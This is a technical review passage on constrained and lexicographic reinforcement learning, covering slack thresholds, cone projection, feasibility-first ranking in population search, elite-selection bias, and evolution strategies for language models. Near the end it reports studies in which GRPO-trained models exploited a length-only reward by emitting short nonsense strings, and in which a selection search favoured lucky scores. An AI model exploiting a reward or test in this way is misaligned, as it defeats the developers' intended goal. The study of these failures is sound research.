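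Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate the problem with a small maze. The start is directly below a bad tile and the goal directly above it. The direct path takes two moves and crosses the tile, while the path around it takes four: right, up, up and left. The first priority is to reach the goal, which gives a reward of 1, and the second is to avoid the bad tile. The best policy takes the longer path.

With a discount factor of 0.99, moving up at the start has a value of 0.99 and moving right has a value of 0.99³, or about 0.970. The slack must be at least 0.0197 to allow the move right. Three moves later, the system is next to the goal. Moving left reaches it and has a value of 1. Moving right only bumps into the wall, but the Bellman equation gives it a value of 0.99, the discounted value of moving left on the next step. The slack must be below 0.01 to rule out moving right here.

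No single slack meets both requirements. With a slack of 0.02, the system can take the path around the tile, but it can also bump into the wall forever, since each bump seems to delay it by only one step. A discount factor below 0.62 would remove the conflict, but developers usually set it close to 1.

A fixed threshold fails in a similar way. If the threshold equals the goal's full reward, only the final move meets it, so the system takes the direct path across the bad tile. If the threshold is low enough to allow the longer path, it also allows the bump. Another failure occurs when the top objective adds up along the way, as collision costs do. An action's value counts only what comes after it, so the system can't account for how much of its allowance it has already used.

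Tercan and Prabhu tried learning the values of the policy's actual behaviour instead of assuming the policy would take the best action next. The policy then oscillated constantly in their experiments.

### Projecting onto cones

The main solution changes the policy directly, without using action values. At each update, the method finds the highest-priority objective that hasn't reached its threshold and calculates the gradient that would improve it. If following this gradient would harm a higher-priority objective, the method projects it onto a cone around that objective's gradient.

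Ordinary gradient projection gives a step at 90° to the protected gradient, which can still harm the protected objective if that objective curves downwards. Tercan and Prabhu's cone requires the angle between the step and the protected gradient to be at most 90° − Δ, so a larger Δ gives more protection.

An optional rule drops the protection for objectives that comfortably meet their thresholds. The delivery robot needs this rule because any increase in its reward also raises its cost. With it, a robot that would otherwise stay at p = 0.02 can raise p to about 0.10. If a step crosses the threshold, cost becomes the objective to improve again.

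Tercan and Prabhu proved that, with small enough steps, each update improves the current objective without lowering any higher-priority objective. The proof assumes smooth, concave objectives, which neural-network policies generally don't have. In a maze where the top objective was to avoid penalties along the path, seven of ten training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with four of ten when the top objective was to reach the goal. The value-based methods fail on these tasks, but the method's success rates are low for such small mazes. On a third task, with six objectives, the method worked only with a suitable Δ.

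Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, criticise both this method and the policy-gradient version of Skalse and colleagues for needing thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards. Their method looks for a direction that doesn't reduce any higher objective and is as close as possible to the lowest objective's gradient. It uses Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto each requirement in turn while keeping track of earlier corrections, and so converges to the nearest direction that meets all the requirements. The algorithm was up to 20 times faster than general-purpose solvers.

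Sometimes no such direction exists. The method therefore chooses at random how many of the top objectives to include in each update, and drops the lowest one if it still can't find a direction. Qiu and colleagues report that it performed better and was more stable than both earlier methods in simulated navigation tasks. But by default this approach also removes the threshold's benefit. The delivery robot's reward always conflicts with its cost, so the method would drop reward every time and lead to p = 0.

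### Restricting lower objectives to near-optimal actions

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extends the action filter to continuous actions, such as the joint movements of a robot arm. It uses soft Q-learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied and so helps to identify many near-optimal actions instead of just one.

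The method learns the top-priority task first. In each state, it then finds the actions whose values are within a threshold ε of the best, called the action indifference space. The next task can use only those actions. In effect, the method adds zero to the value of a permitted action and minus infinity to that of a forbidden one, which turns the ranked objectives into a single score.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U and, as a lower priority, reach a goal above it. Combining two separately learned tasks produced no collisions, but the vehicle sometimes got stuck inside the U. Further training on stored data taught it to back out and go around.

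Rietz and colleagues also compared their method with five alternatives, including versions of PPO with an added penalty for departing from the collision-avoidance policy. Only theirs kept collisions at zero while learning the second task. It earned less reward on that task, partly because some of the other methods drove through the obstacle.

The obstacle suits this approach because collisions have much lower values than other actions, which leaves a wide gap in which to set ε. A per-state threshold could still allow small losses to build up, as in the maze. The researchers list choosing ε by hand as a limitation, and suggest inspecting the values in a few important states to find an ε that excludes the undesired actions.

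### Which preferences require a strict order

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, start from preferences instead of algorithms. Expected utility theory considers choices between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a person who satisfies four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number:

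- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

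Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that dropping the continuity axiom still leaves a form of expected utility, but each outcome may need a list of numbers, with lists compared lexicographically. His theorem doesn't specify how long the list is.

Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First that reduces the list to two numbers. It assumes an outcome so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. This violates continuity, because no mixture that includes the disaster can be as good as a safe outcome. The first number measures the probability of avoiding disaster, and the second is ordinary expected utility, which matters only when two lotteries have the same probability of avoiding disaster.

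The result extends to sequences of decisions if past events are assumed not to affect preferences about the future. Under a condition similar to having a discount factor below 1, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, and the system can find it by comparing action values lexicographically. The Bellman equation therefore works for a strict lexicographic order, and the failures in the maze come from the slack and thresholds.

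A constrained problem violates independence as well as continuity. Under a limit of 0.10, always taking the short route is infeasible and therefore worse than always taking the long one. Suppose one part of each policy is mixed with nine parts of the long route. The first mixture takes the short route on a tenth of trips, which is feasible and earns 0.10, while the second always takes the long route and earns nothing. The first is now preferred, and independence forbids this reversal. A thresholded order on expected cost produces the same reversal, so these axioms support only the strict version.

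### The price of strict priority

Under a strict order, any reduction in cost, however small, outweighs any amount of reward. If the delivery robot had one chance in a million of entering the zone on the long route and none if it stayed in the depot, it would never make a delivery. On the grid, the value-based method stayed near the start, which looks much like this.

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon. They also note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For the delivery robot, for example, any penalty coefficient above 1 gives the same policy as the strict order.

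A threshold answers the objection because the agent stops giving up reward to reduce cost once cost is low enough. The robot in the depot would go out if the threshold were above one in a million. But the developer then has to justify a particular number, as with a cost limit. The axioms also no longer support the objective, and the Bellman equation no longer applies. Above the threshold, the agent still gives up any amount of reward for a small reduction in cost.

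### Conditional rewards for language models

*SPA* (2025) describes language-model alignment as a lexicographic problem in which harmlessness, for example, ranks above helpfulness. The usual approach is to fully optimise one objective before the next, which the paper describes as infeasible for language models. *SPA* instead approximates the order by fine-tuning on pairs of answers.

Applying the lexicographic order to complete outcomes avoids filtering individual actions. In robot control, *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) compares whole trajectories and gives pass-fail tests precedence over indicative tests.

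*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a priority into the reward for each answer. A lower-priority reward is zero unless the higher-priority score reaches a threshold. The GDPO algorithm is a version of GRPO that normalises each reward separately before adding them, much as Constrained GRPO does.

In one experiment, models trained on mathematics problems received one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When the two rewards had equal weight, a small model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, but its accuracy fell. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, while reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

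The researchers then gave the length reward only for correct answers. For each of two sets of problems, the table shows the larger model's accuracy, then the share of its answers over the limit.

| Training | AIME (harder) | MATH (easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% / 85.6% | 93.6% / 26.0% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% / 2.1% | 94.1% / 0.5% |
| GRPO, conditional reward | 53.3% / 29.2% | 93.2% / 2.7% |
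| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% / 0.2% | 93.9% / 0.1% |
| GDPO, conditional reward | 57.7% / 12.3% | 93.9% / 1.4% |

With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy on the harder problems by 4.6 percentage points but made long answers much more common. Accuracy on the easier problems didn't change. Changing the weight on length had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditional.

Liu and colleagues say that this design forces the model to maximise the higher-priority reward first. This holds when comparing individual answers, but not necessarily for the average reward, which is what training maximises. Suppose one model gets 60 per cent of problems right and always writes too much, while another gets 50 per cent right and is always brief. With equal weights and before normalisation, the first has an average reward of 0.6 and the second 1.0, so training favours the less accurate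 model. The more accurate model would have the higher average only if the weight on length were below 0.2. The condition does remove the reward for short, wrong answers.

A conditional reward also doesn't limit how often something happens. Girgis and colleagues contrast it with their learned multipliers, which adjust to a specified violation rate. With a conditional reward, a developer who wanted at most 5 per cent of answers to exceed 4,000 tokens would have to find the right weight by trial and error.

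## Rank-based population search and elite-selection bias

A population search tests many candidate policies, ranks them, and generates new candidates that resemble the best. It needs no gradients, and the ranking can put constraint satisfaction first without a weight on violations. However, candidates can rank highly because they were lucky in testing, and a search that tests more candidates finds more of these lucky ones.

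### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is a simple population search. According to the programming guide Clever Algorithms, Reuven Rubinstein proposed it in 1997 for optimising simulated systems and extended it to combinatorial problems in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of candidates at random from a probability distribution, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and spread for each parameter.
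2. Run each candidate and record its score.
3. Rank the candidates and keep a fixed number of the best, called the elite.
4. Refit the distribution so that its mean and spread match those of the elite.
5. Repeat until the spread is small or the budget runs out.

Suppose a robot has a single setting that works best at 3, and the first six candidates are −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. An elite of three would contain 2, 3 and 4. The mean therefore moves from 1.5 to 3, and the standard deviation falls from 1.7 to 0.8, so the next generation clusters around the right value. (Fitting a distribution to the elite in this way minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, hence the name.)

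Only the order of the candidates determines the elite. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the order unchanged, so the next generation is the same. After the same change, a fixed penalty would need a new coefficient and a learned multiplier would need new gains.

Ranking also discards information about how much better one candidate is than another, which matters when scores are noisy. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, showed that with noisy scores the method maximises a quantile of the score instead of its average. For example, suppose half the candidates always earn 2, while the other half earn 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If the search tests each candidate once and keeps the top 5 per cent, the elite will consist entirely of the second kind, although their average reward is 1. Goschin and colleagues proposed a variant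 that corrects this. Averaging several runs per candidate also reduces the problem.

### Ranking candidates under a constraint

A rank-based search can include a constraint by subtracting a penalty from the reward before ranking, or by ranking every feasible candidate above every infeasible one. The two methods differ in an example with four candidates and a cost limit of 0.10.

| Candidate | Reward | Cost |
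|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 |

| Ranking rule | Order | Order if every reward is 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Reward − 2 × cost | B, C, D, A | A, B, C, D |
| Feasible first | C, D, B, A | C, D, B, A |

Adding reward and cost before ranking makes the scale of the reward matter again. The penalised ranking also puts B first, although B exceeds the limit.

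Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, showed how much the penalty weight can matter. He used a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates by combining and mutating selected ones, to search for the cheapest design for a welded beam under five constraints. He ran it 50 times for each weight, with 80 candidates per generation. With a weight of 1, 13 runs never found a feasible design, and only three came within 10 per cent of the lowest known cost. With larger weights, every run found a feasible design, but most ended with one that cost over 50 per cent more than the best known design. The first feasible candidate then had such a large advantage that its copies took over the population.

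Deb replaced the penalty with three rules for comparing two candidates:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
- Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

This is a thresholded lexicographic order, so it needs no penalty weight. A developer with several constraints still has to put the violations on a common scale.

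A very large penalty ranks candidates in almost the same order, so these rules alone would not prevent a population from converging on its first feasible candidate. Deb therefore added a method that keeps feasible candidates spread out. On nine test problems, his algorithm repeatedly found solutions closer to the optimum than earlier studies had reported. The ranking rules probably account for only part of that improvement.

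Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ranked policies in a similar order. Their method first sorts the candidates by cost. If enough candidates are feasible to fill the elite, it chooses the feasible ones with the highest reward. Otherwise, it chooses those with the lowest cost, whatever their reward.

With exact measurements, this solves the delivery robot's problem. If every candidate starts above the limit of 0.10, the search moves towards lower values of p, the share of short trips. Once enough candidates are feasible, it favours the highest p that meets the limit, and so approaches 0.10 from below. Because the search uses no multiplier, it avoids multiplier overshoot.

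The refitting step does use the size of the reward, because Wen and Topcu weight each elite candidate by its reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the relative weights unchanged, but adding 10 to each makes them more equal. When rewards aren't always positive, they use the exponential of the reward as the weight, so multiplying the rewards does change the relative weights.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to navigate using local sensors, with four combinations of reward and constraint and five runs of each. It found feasible policies in all four. Constrained Policy Optimization, the projection method described earlier, took many more samples to find a feasible policy or converged to an infeasible one. It did worst on constraints that depended on the whole path, such as reaching the goal without ever entering a forbidden region. Gradient methods normally use a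 cost for each step, while a population search needs only one number for the whole path.

When both methods started from a feasible policy, they left the feasible region early in training, although the population search returned sooner. Ranking feasible candidates first therefore doesn't guarantee safety during training. Wen and Topcu also expect their method to need more samples than gradient methods, especially for policies with many parameters, because it can't use past experience to predict how an untested policy will perform. But it can test all the candidates in a generation in parallel.

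With several constraints, the ranking needs another rule. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, ranked candidates by the number of constraints they violated, then by the size of the violations, and then by reward. Under this order, a candidate with one severe violation ranks above a candidate with two trivial ones.

### Letting an infeasible candidate win

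Ranking feasible candidates first can trap a search. If the feasible policies form separate regions, the search can only reach a better region by passing through infeasible policies, which the ranking eliminates.

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, rank candidates with a procedure that sometimes ignores the constraint. It starts with the candidates in random order and repeatedly compares neighbours, swapping them if the second is better. If both are feasible, the comparison is by reward. If either is infeasible, it is by reward with probability P_f and by violation otherwise. The procedure stops when a complete pass makes no swaps, or after a set number of passes.

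With P_f = 0, the ranking always puts feasible candidates first, which Runarsson and Yao call overpenalization. With P_f = 1, it ignores the constraint. They recommend a value below one half because the final answer has to be feasible. In their tests, feasible candidates became hard to find on most problems as P_f approached and exceeded one half.

At their preferred value of 0.45, an infeasible candidate with a higher reward beats a feasible neighbour in 45 per cent of comparisons. It would win a majority of 99 independent comparisons only about 16 per cent of the time. Infeasible candidates can therefore survive and lead the search to another region, but the ranking still favours feasible ones.

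Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 standard problems, with 30 runs each, and reported significantly better results than the latest published ones on all but one problem. This is good evidence that the ranking works, but weaker evidence that it works by helping the search cross infeasible gaps between feasible regions. In one problem, the feasible region consists of separate spheres, but the best point overall is also feasible, so even a search that ignored the constraint could find it.

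*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) describes P_f as a user-defined parameter that replaces penalty factors. Because P_f is a probability, it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but a developer still has to choose it. The method suits a simulator better than a physical robot because it is designed to keep candidates that break the limit.

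### When few candidates are safe

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, used the cross-entropy method to plan actions rather than to search for a policy. At each step, their system generated 500 sequences of eight actions and used learned models to predict the reward and cost of each. It refined the sequences for up to eight rounds with an elite of 12, carried out the first action of the best sequence, then replanned.

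Several neural networks predicted the outcome of each sequence. The system averaged their reward predictions but used the highest predicted cost at each step, so it treated a sequence as unsafe if any network predicted that it would enter a hazard.

Liu and colleagues argue that penalised ranking fails near a hazard because there may be too few safe sequences to fill the elite. Suppose positions below zero are safe, positions above zero are hazardous, and only four of the 500 sequences are safe. An elite of 12 must then include eight unsafe ones. If the safe sequences end at −1 on average and the unsafe ones at +2, the elite's mean is

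(4 × (−1) + 8 × 2) / 12 = 1

When unsafe candidates fill most of the elite places, the next generation is centred inside the hazard and will probably contain even fewer safe sequences. A larger penalty can change which unsafe sequences enter the elite, but it can't create more safe ones.

Their method avoids this by shrinking the elite. If only four sequences are feasible, it refits the distribution to those four, so the mean stays at −1. Wen and Topcu's method would still fill all 12 elite places, adding the eight unsafe candidates with the lowest cost. But if only one sequence is feasible, shrinking the elite leaves the refitted distribution with no spread, and the search stops at that sequence, much as Deb's population converged on its first feasible design.

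In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested their planner on Safety Gym tasks in which a robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds. The random planner tried 5,000 sequences without refining them. Both it and the ordinary cross-entropy planner subtracted a large penalty for violations.

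| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Penalised cross-entropy | Penalised random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| PointGoal2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| CarGoal1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| CarGoal2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner had far fewer violations in every task and earned slightly less reward. All three planners used the same kinds of learned models, so the difference came from how they chose actions. The ranking may not explain all of that difference, because the robust planner also gave much less weight to costs later in the plan than the penalised planner did.

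The planners learned PointGoal1 from about 10,000 steps of experience, while a policy-gradient method with a learned multiplier needed about 4 million. Most of this difference comes from the learned models, since the penalised planners learned just as quickly.

### How selection underestimates cost

The rankings above require each candidate's true cost. In practice, the search has only measurements of that cost, so selection favours candidates whose measurements happen to be good, an effect called elite-selection bias.

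A delivery robot with a true cost of 0.12 passes a 100-trip test of the 0.10 limit about one time in three. In a generation of 100 such robots, about 33 will therefore appear feasible. Their measured cost averages 0.085, but their true cost is still 0.12.

The search then ranks the apparently feasible robots by reward, which for this task is also the share of short trips. The best-ranked robots are those with exactly ten short trips. About 11 of the 100 will have that result, enough to fill an elite of ten. Every robot in the elite therefore violates the limit while appearing to meet it exactly.

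Including some feasible robots doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the robots have a true cost of 0.08 and the other half 0.12. A robot at 0.08 takes exactly ten short trips in 10.2 per cent of tests, while a robot at 0.12 does so in 10.8 per cent, so the elite would contain slightly more violators than compliant robots on average.

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one over the cost limit will pass by chance. A robot with a true cost of 0.20, twice the limit, passes a 100-trip test about once in 175 attempts. The chance that at least one passes is about 6 per cent among 10 such robots, 44 per cent among 100 and 99.7 per cent among 1,000.

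The bias is also large if the search chooses the robot with the lowest measured cost. When every robot's true cost is 0.12, the lowest measurement averages 0.087 among 4 robots, 0.066 among 16 and 0.047 among 100.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average amount by which the best measured score overstates the candidate's true score:

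(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The factor κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. The formula assumes that true scores and errors are normally distributed, and that each selection uses a fresh test.

If the candidates are identical, h² is zero and the winner's advantage is all luck. This becomes a problem late in a search, when refitting has made the candidates similar. Suppose the robots' true costs average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error of a 100-trip test is about 0.03, so real differences account for less than a tenth of the variance in measured cost. An elite with a measured cost of 0.10 would have a true cost of about 0.118, so one round of selection would hardly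 reduce the violation.

### What re-testing, margins and fresh tests do

A developer can test each candidate for longer, test it again or set a stricter target. The table compares these options for two groups of 100 robots, one with a true cost of 0.12 and the other 0.08.

| Check | Passes at 0.12 (should fail) | Passes at 0.08 (should pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trips, at most 10 short | 33 | 82 |
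| Two such tests, passing both | 11 | 68 |
| 100 trips, at most 6 short | 4 | 30 |
| 1,000 trips, at most 100 short | 3 | 99 |

The longest test is the most accurate, but it requires ten times as many trips. The stricter target rejects nearly as many violators without extra trips, but it also rejects most of the feasible robots. In a search, the stricter target would push the population further inside the limit and reduce its reward.

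A second test also gives an unbiased estimate of cost if the developer ignores the first. The 33 robots that passed the first test would have an average cost of about 0.12 on new trips. Combining the two tests would bias the estimate, because the first test's results partly reflect the luck that got those robots selected. Choosing the best robots from the second test would create a new bias, so the final estimate needs trips that were not used in any selection.

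Reusing the same test set makes selection bias worse. Suppose the test consists of 100 fixed delivery requests, and each robot always chooses the same route for the same request. A robot might take the short route on 12 per cent of all requests but on only eight of those 100. It and its close copies would pass every time. Over many generations, the search could produce robots that behave well on those 100 requests but take the short route just as often on others. Drawing new requests for each generation prevents a robot from passing repeatedly because of one lucky set, although each new selection is still biased.

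A planner that uses a learned model to compare 500 action sequences also tends to choose ones whose cost the model underestimates, and re-evaluating them with the same model repeats the error. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) therefore add a margin to the predicted cost that grows with the model's uncertainty. Their method scales the margin up when the real cost exceeds the limit and down when it is below the limit.

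One test used a constrained cross-entropy planner with an adaptive margin to control a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The cost limit was 152, and the robot finished with an average cost of 144. Fewer than two of its 100 training episodes exceeded the limit. Without the margin, the same planner broke the limit much more often, while a large fixed margin stopped the robot from learning to run. In a harder racing task that used camera images and allowed no skidding, the adaptive margin reduced violations, but the car still skidded in about 93 of 200 training episodes.

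### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

In October 2026, Hu and Tang measured selection bias in language models that try to improve their own instructions. In each round, a model saw some of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The system scored each version on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. It reused the same items for up to 20 rounds. (Other searches, called evolution strategies, apply selection or weighting to random changes in a model's weights.)

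In the main study, Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters classified questions, sorted banking queries or solved GSM8K mathematics problems. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance, ran eight seeds per setting and checked the results on 600 held-out items.

With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the banking task with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

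Using more selection items sometimes produced better instructions as well as better estimates. On question classification, increasing the number of items from 16 to 256 raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for the larger one. The increase made no clear difference on GSM8K.

In separate runs that scored every rewrite on held-out items, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites after the first round were real improvements. With 16 items, the best rewrite's real advantage over the others in its round was 1 to 51 per cent of its measured advantage.

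Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite might seem to be the answer. Hu and Tang tried three alternatives to the greedy rule, which accepts any measured improvement:

- **A significance test** accepted a rewrite only if its advantage was unlikely to be due to chance. On question classification, it gave up 7.4 points of held-out gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.
- **A calibrated rule** used earlier runs to estimate each rewrite's true gain. With 16 items, it finished 2.1 points below the greedy rule on average, with a standard error of 1.1.
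- **Select then confirm** chose a rewrite on half the items and required it to win on the other half too. With 16 items, it finished 1.6 points below the greedy rule, with a standard error of 1.2.

None of the alternatives beat greedy selection over whole runs, although the average differences for the last two were small enough to be chance. Hu and Tang suggest this may be because a lucky score makes the current instructions harder to beat, so the greedy rule automatically becomes stricter, but they did not isolate the effect. They also tried drawing new items every round in one setting, with three seeds, and the final gain didn't improve.

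Progress was measured better by an independent check, which scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the search had never used. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-item run uses to score candidates. Detecting a gain of only a few points would take several hundred items.

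The bias also affected GEPA, an evolutionary search that keeps a pool of candidate instructions. When GEPA started from its own best program for question classification, its score on 16 validation items rose by a further 25 points, but the real gain was 1.6 points.

Hu and Tang measured accuracy, which is a reward, and their loops had no constraint, so applying their results to constraint violations is an inference. The statistical argument still applies, because a measured violation rate is also an average over a limited number of items, and a search that selects for low measured rates will favour underestimates. But the size of the bias could be quite different, especially for rare violations. If the limit is 1 per cent, a language model that gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of prompts has a 72 per cent chance of passing a test of 16 prompts and an 11 per cent chance of passing one of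 256, so about 11 in a population of 100 such models would pass even the larger test.

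## Evolution strategies compared with reinforcement learning on language models

An evolution strategy is a population search that can train every weight in a language model. It moves the model towards changes that scored well and away from changes that scored badly, whereas the cross-entropy method uses only the best-scoring candidates. Researchers have so far used evolution strategies on language models with a reward but no cost limit. Their experiments therefore show what happens to requirements that the training leaves out, such as that a short answer should still be correct or that a model should keep its earlier abilities.

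### How the weights change

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, first released in September 2025, trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters this way. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to every weight in each copy. Copy n has weights θ + σε_n, where θ is the current set of weights, ε_n is a list of standard normal random numbers and σ sets the size of the noise.
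2. Have each copy answer the training prompts, and average its rewards to get a score R_n.
3. Standardise the scores: Z_n = (R_n − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores).
4. Move the model along the score-weighted average of the noise: θ ← θ + (α/N) × (Z_1ε_1 + … + Z_Nε_N), where α is the step size.

They used only 30 copies, while earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks.

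The third step applies GRPO's formula to models instead of answers. GRPO uses the standardised scores to make particular answers more or less likely, which requires calculating gradients through the network. An evolution strategy uses less memory because it only has to run the copies of the model.

### Standardised scores and ranks

Many evolution strategies replace each score with its rank, but Qiu and colleagues left this out to keep the algorithm simple. Suppose five copies score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.90. Standardising these scores gives the last copy a weight of +2.00 and the others weights between −0.60 and −0.40, so the model moves towards the outlier and away from the other four. Standardising their ranks instead would give weights of −1.41, −0.71, 0, +0.71 and +1.41.

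Ranking would limit the influence of a copy that had found a loophole in the reward, but it would also treat a meaningless difference of 0.01 like a meaningful one. Standardising already makes the update independent of the reward's scale, so ranking would have no advantage in that respect.

The choice between ranking and standardised scores would matter more with a cost limit. With ranking, a developer could place every copy within the limit above every copy that exceeds it, as Deb's rules do. With standardised scores, the developer would have to combine reward and cost into one number, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight.

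Some form of normalisation seems to help. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher training rewards with standardised scores than with raw ones in a matched test on mathematics problems. Cho and Han argue in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that reward design and normalisation largely explain why some researchers succeed with a population of one while others need about 30.

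### Training for short answers

To test what happens when a reward leaves out something important, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give short answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so a wrong answer of the right length received the maximum reward.

The training set had only two prompts, one on the sum of 3 + 5 and one on whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The listed answers were "8" and "No". The researchers tested the trained models on eight other simple questions, such as the capital of France, sampling 20 answers to each. They ran each setting four times and measured the reward and the KL divergence from the original model.

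| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Short nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, KL coefficient 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL coefficient 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | In some runs |
| GRPO, KL coefficient 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | None |
| GRPO, KL coefficient 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | None |
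| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | None |

With a KL coefficient of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did this, even without a KL penalty. It reached a similar reward with less divergence, and its results varied much less between runs.

The averages exclude the runs that produced nonsense, so the first two rows cover only GRPO's better runs. This may be why divergence appears to rise with the KL penalty, although the variation between runs is also large enough to explain the rise.

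The experiment is small, and eight runs without nonsense are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The models also stopped well short of the maximum reward of 1, which requires a perfect length match. A reward of 0 corresponds to an error of 2,000 characters, so 0.919 means an average error of about 160 characters. Harder training might have produced failures that did not appear in these runs. Neither measurement checks correctness, though Qiu and colleagues treat low KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its abilities, and report that it correlates strongly with question-answering performance.

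### Why nonsense might be harder to reach

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy avoids nonsense because it improves the average reward of many models with weights close to the current ones. When a model exploits the reward, models with similar weights seldom score well, so the average is low.

Suppose sensible short answers earn a reward of 0.9 across a wide range of weights, while a nonsense solution earns 1 if one particular weight is within half a σ of the right value and 0 otherwise. Only about 38 per cent of the copies centred on the nonsense solution would fall within that range, so their average reward would be about 0.38 and training would favour the sensible answers.

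Another proposed explanation is that the two methods explore differently. GRPO samples each token at random, so it has many chances to produce a meaningless symbol that happens to earn a high reward. In the evolution strategy, each copy of the model always chooses its most probable next token, and the only randomness is in the weights.

This explanation is a hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues did not measure the neighbourhoods of the nonsense solutions, and they say their broader idea, that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward, still needs direct evidence. Some bad solutions could also be surrounded by models that score well. A model that answered "No" to every question would score almost perfectly on both training prompts. If most nearby models did the same, averaging their scores would not protect against that solution.

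### Forgetting after the task is learned

A model can also lose abilities that the training prompts never test. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues looked for this in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026). They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 200 examples of Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. During training they also tested the model on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

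With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best level. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. It had also changed nearly all of the weights, while about 95 per cent of GRPO's changes were close to zero.

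Abdi and colleagues concluded that the large, dense changes caused the forgetting. Their evidence is an association in one model, which was trained on one task and given one test of its earlier abilities.

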